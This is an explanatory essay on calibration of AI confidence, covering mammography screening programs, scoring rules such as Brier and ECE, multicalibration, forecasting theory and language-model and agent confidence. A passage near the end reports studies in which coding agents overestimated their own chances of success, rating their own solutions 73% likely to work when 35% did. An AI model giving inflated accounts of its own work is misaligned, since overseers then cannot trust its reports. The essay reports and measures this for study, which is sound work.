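# Calibrated Confidence in AI Systems, and How It Differs from Explanation and Trust

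## An answer's reliability, its reasons and whether to rely on it

An AI system's confidence in an output is the probability it assigns to that output being correct. Its confidence is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the outputs are correct, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with 80% confidence are right. Designers and regulators often pursue calibration along with two other goals, explaining why a system produced an output and getting people to trust the system as much as it deserves.

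Suppose a program analyses a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and returns the word "cancer". A radiologist can ask how likely that is to be right, why the program returned it, and whether to call the woman back for more tests. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial program Lunit INSIGHT MMG and one other program on past scans from a Norwegian hospital. Lunit INSIGHT MMG gives each breast a risk score from 0 to 100% and, from 10% upwards, marks the suspicious regions on the image with a heat map. The score bears on how likely cancer is, and the heat map gives at least part of a reason. People still decide whether to recall the woman. In Norway, two radiologists grade every scan independently, and a meeting settles any case in which either of them saw something suspicious.

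An explanation is an account of what produced an output or what supports it, such as a heat map that traces a high score to a cluster of calcium deposits. An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output, and it can be convincing without being faithful.

Trust is a person's attitude to a system, while reliance is acting on its output. A system is trustworthy if it deserves both, but people can trust a bad system or ignore a good one.

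*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish study of the same product, describes the product's score for a lesion as the likelihood that the lesion is malignant. A radiologist can know how far to believe that percentage only if someone has counted, for example, whether about nine in ten lesions scored 90% are cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues instead looked at the 5% of examinations with the highest scores, and slightly under 90% of those women did not have cancer. This does not show that the score is miscalibrated. The top 5% is defined by rank, so it may include some quite modest percentages. The score is still informative, because cancer was found, at screening or between screenings, in a little over one in ten of the top group but in fewer than one in a hundred of all the examinations.

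The problem is easier to see with Transpara, a rival product that rates each lesion from 1 to 100. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (Mathur, McNally and colleagues, 2025) compared Transpara's ratings with laboratory results for 212 lesions at a New York hospital system. Of the 50 lesions rated 75 or more, 40% were malignant. The rating is a measure of suspicion and is not presented as a probability, but a doctor who took 75 to mean "75% likely" would have expected cancer nearly twice as often as it occurred. Radiologists had also already chosen all these lesions for biopsy. Among ordinary screening patients, the same rating would presumably correspond to cancer even less often, so the meaning of a score depends on whose scans the program is scoring.

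A program's reasons can help a doctor decide whether to rely on its answer. Martiniussen and colleagues had two radiologists review the programs' marks on 120 high-scoring scans of women who stayed free of cancer. Lunit's marks were only on calcifications in 72% of the scans, and the radiologists judged most of the scans plainly negative. A heat map can give a doctor grounds to discount a high score. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the radiologists knew the women were healthy and the original readers had also cleared the scans.

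The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading Supports Safe Workload Reduction* describes a Dutch team's model that outputs a probability of malignancy and, separately, a measure of how certain that estimate is. The model alone decides whether to recall a patient when its certainty is high, and two radiologists read the scan when it is low. The team tested this on 41,469 past examinations. Someone still had to choose how much certainty is enough, which depends on how the harm of a missed cancer weighs against a radiologist's time.

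### Where a model's probabilities come from

Programs like these are classifiers, which sort inputs into classes (here, cancer and no cancer). Most modern ones are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions or more adjustable numbers. For each image, a typical network computes one raw score per class. Raw scores can be any size and can be negative, so a final step called softmax turns them into numbers that have the form of probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to one.

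Softmax turns scores of 2 for cancer and 0 for no cancer into confidences of 0.88 and 0.12, and scores of 4 and 0 into 0.98 and 0.02. The answer is "cancer" both times, and only the confidence differs. Softmax ensures that the confidences add up to 1, but it doesn't compare them with how many such patients turn out to have the disease.

The adjustable numbers are set during training. Developers give the network examples with known answers, called training data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers to give the right answers higher probabilities. The developers then measure the network's performance on test data, examples not used in training, because a network can do well on familiar images by memorising them. The second program in the Norwegian study met this condition because its developers had used none of the hospital's scans.

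Test data may not represent the cases that a system will meet in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography program in Britain's National Health Service, first tested the program on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it on current patients at 12 sites without letting it affect their care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the program needed different thresholds for flagging a case. Engineers call such a difference a distribution shift, and it can make probabilities that were accurate in testing inaccurate in use.

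A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is also a classifier. It has a very large number of classes, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. The software picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

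A chatbot computes probabilities throughout its answer to a medical question, but they are probabilities of words. If it gives "cancer" a probability of 0.5 and "malignancy" 0.4, both words express the same diagnosis, and neither number is the chance that the patient is ill. Estimating the probability that an answer is correct from these numbers takes further work.

### Weather forecasters and other people

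Meteorologists were checking probabilities against outcomes long before neural networks existed. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, argued that every forecast should carry a number indicating its weight, and he published his own record of 1,951 predictions. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to then, reports that 98.5% of the forecasts Cooke had marked as almost certain came true, as did 93.8% of those marked as being of normal probability and 78.7% of those marked as doubtful. A reader who took "doubtful" in its everyday sense would have ignored many correct forecasts.

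Scoring forecasters gives them a reason to aim for a good score rather than report what they believe. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, addressed this problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He complained that under many scoring systems, forecasters did better by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. To remedy this, he proposed a score for probability forecasts. For each possible outcome, it squares the difference between the stated probability and 1 if the outcome occurred, or 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of these squares for each forecast, averaged over all forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

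Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely, and her forecast will be scored, with lower scores being better. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.42. If she says 100%, it is 0.60, and if she says 50%, she scores 0.50 whether or not it rains. She therefore does best to state what she believes.

The score also rewards knowledge. Brier worked through ten real forecasts from a period when it rained on three occasions out of ten. They scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 that repeating "30%" every time would have scored. He also saw that forecasts whose probabilities match observed frequencies well are useful only if the forecaster can often go close to 0 or 100% and be right to do so.

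Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, but most other people were overconfident, except on easy questions. In a year of Weather Bureau rain forecasts from 1967 and 1968, the stated probabilities for the period immediately ahead differed from the observed frequencies by only 0.03 on average. When experimenters asked people for ranges that would miss the true value of a quantity only 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

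The review includes a 1962 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which undergraduates looked at personality-test profiles of hospital patients and judged whether each man was there for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. Oskamp trained some of them to judge better, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their average confidence stayed at 0.78. He trained others in calibration, and their confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.74 while their accuracy stayed at 68%. This second group's confidence moved closer to their accuracy, even though they had learned nothing more about the patients.

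An error of a few points in a probability often hardly matters, as Lichtenstein and colleagues admit, because many decisions come out the same anyway. They give a medical example where it does matter. A doctor must choose between treatments for two conditions, A and B, and the treatment for A is the better choice once the probability of A reaches 0.4. If the doctor puts it at 0.45 when a calibrated estimate would be 0.35, the patient gets the wrong treatment. The 0.4 threshold depends on the benefits and harms of the treatments, which the probability doesn't measure.

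Writers still quote the definition that the statistician A. P. Dawid gave in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events to which he assigns a probability of 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time in the long run. The 1976 review had already defined calibration in much the same way, but Dawid added a theorem. It shows that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the mathematical rules, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that he will prove well calibrated, however bad his record so far. Dawid remarked that no realistic forecaster would have that much faith in himself. The theorem is therefore awkward for the view that being rational means holding probabilities that obey those rules.

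Dawid also repeated Brier's warning more sharply. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Checking calibration requires only a list of probabilities and a record of what happened, so it doesn't matter how the forecaster arrived at the probabilities. That made it easy to apply the test to machines, whose workings are often harder to describe than a forecaster's reasoning.

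### One chapter for all three

Product designers often treat confidence as a kind of explanation. For example, *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google PAIR's People + AI Guidebook for designers, lists displays of confidence among the kinds of explanation. It argues that nobody should trust AI products completely, because they work with probabilities and will sometimes be wrong. Users therefore have to know when to go along with a prediction and when to use their own judgement. Since explanations give them that knowledge, the chapter concludes that "explainability and trust are inherently linked".

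The chapter's running example is an app that identifies plants. It may show a hiker a message that a plant is probably poison oak because it has certain features, or it may show only "Poison oak (80%)". Google PAIR acknowledges that the second kind of display works "rather than stating why or how" the system reached its decision, but still counts it as an explanation. One practical reason to do so is that most models produce such numbers anyway, whereas even the developers may not know the reasons for a prediction. Another is that the hiker can use either display to decide whether to touch the plant. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise includes a system's ability to identify its own limits among its principles of explainable AI.

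The grouping changes the standard by which designers judge a confidence figure. Google PAIR advises them to consider leaving confidence out if it has no effect on users' decisions or could create mistrust, and suggests asking users how far they trust a recommendation and what would make them trust it more. It also warns that a misleadingly high figure may lead people to accept a result blindly. These are reasonable concerns for interface design, but finding out whether plants labelled poison oak with 80% confidence are poison oak 80% of the time requires checking the plants, not interviewing users. Even from the chapter's sample notice that an app "categorizes images with 80% confidence on average", users can't tell how often the app is right.

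The word "calibrate" adds to the confusion. In the chapter it refers to the user's trust, which designers should help match to the system's abilities, whereas Brier and Dawid were concerned with the forecaster's probabilities. A team could calibrate users' trust well and the system's probabilities badly, or the reverse.

Calibrated confidence, explanation and trust may be one goal or three. For the hiker and the radiologist, reliability, reasons and trust all serve a single decision, so someone designing for them may fairly treat the three as parts of one job. Oskamp's students suggest the three are separate, since their confidence improved without any better grasp of the patients. If success at one regularly brought success at the others, there would be little reason to separate them. But if a system can have accurate probabilities and no reasons to offer, or win trust with reasons unrelated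 to how often it is right, then each needs its own methods and tests.

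## What calibration means and how it is measured

In symbols, a system is calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c that the system gives.

The bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the probability that an output is correct given that its confidence is c. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration this way and add that no practical system achieves it perfectly.

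Calibration is a property of a set of outputs, not of a single output. Suppose a program assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a cancer diagnosis, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The program may still be calibrated, because one in ten of its answers at that confidence should be wrong. A single wrong answer rules out perfect calibration only if its confidence was 1. To check calibration at any other value, someone has to collect many outputs with that confidence and count how many are correct.

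Calibration measures also differ in which probabilities they check. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, describe a system that estimates a patient has a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Most earlier studies checked only the top answer, here the benign tumour. But the doctor may care more about the 10% chance of aggressive cancer, and a system can be calibrated for its top answers while its smaller probabilities are badly off. Kumar and colleagues therefore define a separate measure that covers every class. The examples below use the simpler case of one answer that is either right or wrong.

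### Three systems with the same accuracy

Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions, each about a different patient, and each system gets 70 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. System B gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 25 are right. System C divides the answers as B does but gives the first group 0.99 and the second 0.8.

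| System | Confidence (answers right) | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 (70 of 100) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.9 (45 of 50); 0.5 (25 of 50) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.738 | 0.170 |
| C | 0.99 (45 of 50); 0.8 (25 of 50) | 0.70 | 0.195 | 0.738 | 0.219 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A and B have no gap at any confidence level they use. C's confidence is 0.09 too high on one half of its answers and 0.30 too high on the other, so its ECE is 0.195.

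AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures discrimination, or how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. B has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 of them and the two tie in 850, so the AUC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.738. C has the same AUC because only the order of the confidences counts. A's answers all have the same confidence, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

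Suppose a clinic acts on an answer without a doctor's check only if the confidence is above 0.75. With A, it never acts, and changing the threshold would not help. With B, it acts on 50 answers and makes five mistakes. With C, it acts on all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would make C as safe as B, but the clinic would have to study C's record to find that out.

A has the weakness Dawid saw in a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, conclude that "calibration is orthogonal to accuracy", meaning that a system can have either without the other. The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. A program that gave every woman in the Norwegian mammography study the same tiny probability of cancer could have been almost perfectly calibrated and no help in finding tumours.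 *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) includes a similar warning about heavily skewed data.

"Orthogonal" is a little too strong, though, because a calibrated system's average confidence has to equal its accuracy. A calibrated system that is right 70% of the time can't report 0.9 confidence on every answer. A's constant 0.7 would help a hospital decide whether to use the system, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide which answers to check.

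### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. When there are only two outcomes, the two squares in Brier's original version are equal, and most researchers now count just one. This halves the score and makes 1 the worst possible result. A right answer with confidence c then scores (1 − c)², a wrong one scores c², and the system's score is the average. For B, the 45 right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the five wrong ones 0.81 each and the remaining 50 answers 0.25 each. The total is 17, or 0.170 per answer.

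The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The first step in computing them is to group the answers that have the same confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, so, despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is high when the system has separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, which for all three systems is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.210.

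A has perfect reliability and no resolution, so its score is 0 − 0 + 0.210 = 0.210. B's two groups each differ from the overall accuracy by 0.2, which gives a resolution of 0.040 and a score of 0 − 0.040 + 0.210 = 0.170. C has the same resolution as B, but its gaps of 0.09 and 0.30 give a reliability of 0.049, so its score is 0.049 − 0.040 + 0.210 = 0.219. C scores slightly worse than A, even though only C separates good answers from bad, because C's overconfidence adds 0.049 to its score while its resolution subtracts only 0.040.

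C's fault is much easier to repair than A's. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) consider replacing each forecast in a forecaster's record with the frequency of the event on the occasions when that forecast was made. This lowers the Brier score by exactly the reliability term. If we replace C's 0.99 with 0.9 and its 0.8 with 0.5, C becomes B without any new information about the patients. Foster and Hart also prove that a forecaster can get the same improvement in the long run without hindsight, for any sequence of outcomes, by replacing each forecast with the average outcome on the earlier occasions when she made it. A can't be repaired this way because it needs information about which of its answers are doubtful. Foster and Hart regard the ability to sort cases like this as the mark of expertise, so they recommend testing experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

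One line of algebra explains why the Brier score rewards honest reports, as it did for the rain forecaster. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability q of being right, and reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when p equals q, so she does best to report what she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking scores lack it. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between her report and the outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

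The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened, so the penalty for a confident mistake grows without limit. On this score (using natural logarithms), A gets 0.611, B gets 0.509 and C gets 0.693, which is almost the same as a system would get by giving 0.5 to every answer. On the Brier score, C does clearly better than such a system, with 0.219 against 0.250. The logarithmic score penalizes C's five mistakes at 0.99 more heavily, so choosing between the two scores requires a judgement about how bad a confident error is.

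### Expected calibration error and its defects

Many researchers want a number for calibration alone, and for language models the most common choice is ECE, according to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). Real systems rarely give the same confidence twice, so the person measuring them first sorts the outputs into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. The formula is

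ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|,

where N is the number of outputs, n_k is the number in bin k, accuracy_k is the share of those that are correct, and confidence_k is their average confidence. The sum runs over all the bins.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. C's points, at (0.99, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.5), lie below it. Guo and colleagues note that the basic diagram doesn't show how many outputs are in each bin, which is one reason to use a summary number as well. They also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin (0.30 for C) and suits uses where any large error is dangerous.

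Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, it treats overconfidence and underconfidence as equally bad. A system that sorts the answers as C does but gives the two halves confidences of 0.71 and 0.30 would have gaps of 0.19 and 0.20. Its ECE would be 0.195, the same as C's, though it is underconfident in both halves. But the two problems have different consequences. Bhatt and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that passes a case to a doctor when it is too unsure. An underconfident system wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right, while an overconfident one leads to unnecessary or missed treatment. Comparing average confidence with accuracy shows whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, at least when its gaps mostly have the same sign.

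The choice of bins can matter even more. Suppose a system gives a confidence of 0.66 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.74 to another 50, of which 25 are right. With five bins of equal width, all the answers fall between 0.6 and 0.8. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is 0. With ten bins, the two halves separate and the ECE is 0.24. The system is more confident in the less accurate half, but the five-bin ECE does not show this because the two errors cancel.

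Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can hide error but never add it. They also showed that, for any set of bins, there are cases in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures after adjusting its confidences to improve calibration. With the usual 15 bins, the calibration error was about 0.02, but using finer bins, they found that it was at least twice that.

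However, using more bins can make ECE less reliable, because each bin then holds fewer outputs. Suppose that each of A's answers really does have a 0.7 chance of being right. On 100 questions, A will get exactly 70 right less than one time in ten. Its accuracy will typically differ from 0.7 by nearly 0.04, and since ECE counts differences in either direction as positive, A's expected ECE is also nearly 0.04, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose its confidences vary slightly around 0.7, and we sort the answers into ten bins of ten. The expected ECE rises to about 0.11, although the system is as well calibrated as before.

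Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this sampling bias by simulation. They generated artificial outputs that were perfectly calibrated by construction and had the same spread of confidences as a real image classifier, then repeatedly measured ECE on samples of 200. The results were systematically well above zero. The bias also affects the choice of method for adjusting confidence. They compared three such methods, including temperature scaling, on ten image classifiers. The method that was best by standard ECE was also best by their most careful estimate for only three of the ten classifiers. With a version of ECE that adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence, the two matched for seven. They also found that bins holding equal numbers of outputs give more accurate results than bins of equal width.

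*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error for a system whose confidence varies continuously, however many cases it uses. This is because accuracy could in principle change sharply between confidences of 0.701 and 0.702, and no finite sample could reveal every such change. A, B and C don't have this problem because they give only one or two confidence values. For other systems, it is usually reasonable to assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

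Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that doesn't use bins. It sorts the outputs by confidence and calculates each one's error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. It then multiplies the errors of neighbouring outputs and averages the products. If the system is calibrated, positive and negative errors balance and the products average zero. If it is overconfident at some level, neighbouring errors there tend to both be negative, which makes their product positive. On average, this measure never overstates the true squared error, so a large value is good evidence of miscalibration.

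ECE is also not a proper scoring rule. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, a 2026 paper, includes an example in which a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets an ECE of 0 by misreporting them. Suppose that 53 of the 100 events a forecaster has called 50% likely came true, and she now knows that the next six events won't happen. If she calls those 50% likely as well, her record at that level becomes 53 out of 106, or exactly 50%. Under the Brier score, each false report would have incurred a penalty of 0.25.

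According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), every calibration measure known at the time had this flaw. Researchers have since found measures without it for a fixed batch of cases, and *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that squaring the gaps in a suitable way is enough, as long as the choice of bins doesn't depend on the outcomes. For forecasts made one after another, the 2026 paper proves that no measure can reward honesty perfectly and also meet two basic requirements, roughly that correct forecasts get a low error and clearly wrong ones get a high error, but it finds measures that come close.

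### Patients for whom the average is wrong

A system can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident about some of the people it is used on. Suppose that 40 of the 50 answers to which B gives a confidence of 0.9 are about older patients and ten are about younger ones. If 39 of the 40 and six of the ten are right, the total is still 45 out of 50, so B's ECE is still 0. But these answers are right 97.5% of the time for older patients and only 60% of the time for younger ones. Bhatt and colleagues explain how this could happen with breast cancer. Because the disease is more common in older people, the training data may include few younger patients, and the system may make more errors about them.

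Calibration alone can't determine whether 0.9 is the right figure for a particular 35-year-old patient. The figure is accurate across all patients who receive it, but much too high for the younger ones. She belongs to both groups, so someone has to decide which groups matter.

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) propose checking calibration in many groups at once. A system is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each one. That is, for each group and each predicted probability v, the average true probability among the members who receive v must be within a chosen tolerance of v, apart from a small fraction of members. The groups can overlap, and they can be all the groups that a certain kind of simple program could pick out from the data, such as every combination of four attributes.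 They need not correspond to age, race or sex.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed multicalibration to make predictions fairer. They imagine a lender that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. In one disadvantaged community, repayment is less likely on average, and the lender gives everyone there the same low probability. These predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, in the same way as A's, but a lender that relies on them turns away members who would have repaid. If the data help identify those members, multicalibration requires the lender to use that information.

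Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm for calibrating a system within many groups. It can start from any existing system and correct it group by group, leaving its predictions no further from the true probabilities than before. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but much faster as the tolerance for calibration error shrinks. In the simplest version of their analysis, which they then improve on, halving either the tolerance or the size of the smallest group multiplies the data requirement by 64. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to very small groups. It also doesn't cover groups that the data don't identify, and calibration for every conceivable group would amount to perfect prediction.

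Even multicalibration doesn't ensure that errors fall equally on different groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe forecasts for ten winter days in two cities, with an 80% chance of rain each day in one and 20% in the other. It rains on eight days in the first and two in the second, as predicted. The first city's mayor could still complain that her city's sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while the other city's were given 20%. Other researchers had already proved that, except in special cases, no system can be calibrated for two groups and also give people with the same outcome the same average score in both. The mayor's complaint seems weak to meteorologists, since nobody could have identified the sunny days in advance. It might be stronger if the forecasts were about people and the two groups had unequal chances to begin with.

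### A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather

System A is calibrated because its constant 0.7 happens to match its accuracy. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without even knowing the average frequency of the event. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature. In the usual version, the forecaster announces a probability of rain each day and Nature decides whether it rains. Nature can know the forecaster's method and all her past forecasts, and can try to make her as poorly calibrated as possible.

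If the forecaster's method involves no chance, Nature can work out each forecast in advance, then send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine whenever it isn't. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from the observed frequency. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, Nature can't know today's forecast before it decides on the weather. Foster and Vohra showed that the forecaster can then bring her probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as she likes, whatever Nature does.

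Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof, which he first found in 1995, that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated without knowing Nature's strategy for deciding the weather. She chooses from a fixed list of probabilities, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, for a fixed number of days. If she knew Nature's strategy, including any odds it uses, she could announce each day's true probability, rounded to the nearest value on the list, and over enough days she would be nearly calibrated. So she has a good reply to each strategy Nature might use, including the randomised ones. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It implies that she then also has a single randomised strategy that is good against all of Nature's strategies.

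Hart's proof shows that N³ days are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. The total error over T days therefore grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. That remained the best known rate for more than two decades. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, lowered the exponent to about 0.663, so a forecaster who knows nothing about what it is predicting can become calibrated slightly faster than Foster and Vohra's result implied.

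In a later review, *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra conclude that calibration can't distinguish a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knows the true probabilities, so a good calibration record doesn't prove understanding. The result depends on the forecaster learning the outcome after each forecast and adjusting, which limits how far it applies to AI systems. A program that issues thousands of diagnoses before the first biopsy result comes back can't adjust this way.

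A stricter test checks calibration separately on different sets of days. If rain and sunshine strictly alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated overall, but checking the odd and even days separately exposes her. This is the same idea as multicalibration, with sets of days in place of groups of patients. But Foster and Vohra report that stricter checks don't solve the problem, because for any list of them that one could write down, even an infinite one, some randomised method passes them all. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result about tests that give their verdict after a fixed number of days. If such a test would very probably pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can very probably pass it too. She may need a great deal of computing power, though. Lance Fortnow and Vohra later devised a quick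 test that she could pass only by factoring large numbers.

Proper scoring rules are still useful for comparing forecasters, although they don't overcome Sandroni's theorem. B's Brier score of 0.170 is better than A's 0.210 on the same questions, and A could not have closed the gap by adjusting its one confidence figure. Whether 0.170 is a good score depends on how predictable the answers were. B may have done as well as any system could if half of the questions were as unpredictable as coin tosses, but it did badly if a specialist could have answered nearly all of them.

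## What a model's confidence refers to

A probability is always the probability of some event. A forecaster's 70% refers to rain in a certain place on a certain day, and anyone there can check whether it rained. When people speak of a language model's confidence, they may have any of five events in mind:

- the next token is this one;
- the answer is this exact string of words;
- an answer with this meaning is true;
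- every claim in a long reply is true;
- the model will complete a task.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the model gives "It's Paris" a probability of 0.35, "Paris" 0.30, "The capital is Paris" 0.20, "The capital of France is Paris" 0.10 and "It's Lyon" 0.05. Four of the five strings give the same answer, and their probabilities add up to 0.95. The model looks unsure if we consider only the most likely string, which has a probability of 0.35. The most likely first token is "It", at 0.40, which doesn't name a city.

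The usual training method encourages this spreading. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, point out that it treats "placed", "positioned" and "put" as competing answers, though any of them could complete the sentence "this sticker can be … here". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimate the probability of a meaning by asking a model each question 50 times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing and taking the largest group's share as the confidence. Semantic entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, also starts by grouping answers by meaning.

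Even the 0.95 is only the probability that the model will answer Paris. A model whose training text often names Sydney as the capital of Australia may give that wrong answer nearly every time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, note that methods based on repeated answers usually rely on the unstated assumption that how often a model gives an answer matches the probability the model assigns to that answer being true.

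Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why the frequency of an answer might match its accuracy. If the answers a model gives 70% of the time were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probabilities would reduce its training error, so training should tend to close the gap. This works only if the model can predict, before writing anything, which answer it will give. In their experiments, models that had only learned to predict text were nearly always well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly, but often were not when they reasoned step by step first on mathematics problems.

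A long reply is harder to get entirely right than any one of its claims. If it makes 20 claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36. If the errors always occur together, that chance is 0.95. A single confidence figure beside the reply is therefore ambiguous unless the designer says whether it refers to the average claim or to all of them.

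A model's confidence in its answers to related questions can be inconsistent. Matta and colleagues tested this with two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so a model's confidence in the whole should never exceed its confidence in the second step once it has the director's name. When they estimated confidence from repeated answers, one of Alibaba's Qwen models broke this rule on 31% of the questions.

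Task completion matters most for agents, language models that act in a series of steps, such as editing files and running programs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It rejects defining confidence as the probability that the current step is correct, because many routes can lead to success and a single step often has no definite right answer.

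In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability of success on 100 programming tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed solutions produced by the same model, it estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the solutions worked. A model's estimate also depends on the information it has. On one task involving a web browser, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt and 82% after seeing a plausible solution, which then failed. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances from the task description alone, and all of them were overconfident. On one set of tasks, they overestimated their chances by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

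### A fair coin and an unfamiliar coin

Two events can have the same probability for different reasons. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has never been tossed and may be weighted either way. For both, 0.5 is a reasonable probability of heads. If each coin then lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the probability for the fair coin stays at 0.5, but someone who began by treating every possible bias of the unfamiliar coin as equally likely should raise its probability to 0.75.

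Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from chance or noise in the matter itself, and epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) observes that a single toss of the unfamiliar coin involves both. We can separate them using the Brier score. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25 for either coin. More tosses can't improve this for the fair coin. For the unfamiliar one, learning the exact bias would lower the expected score to 0.167 on average, so 0.083, or a third of the original score, is epistemic.

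The difference matters when someone has to decide what to do about a doubtful answer. A model might give 0.5 both to an answer about an obscure poet's birthplace and to heads on tomorrow's coin toss. Looking it up should help with the birthplace but not with the coin toss, and a user can't tell from the 0.5 alone which kind of case she has.

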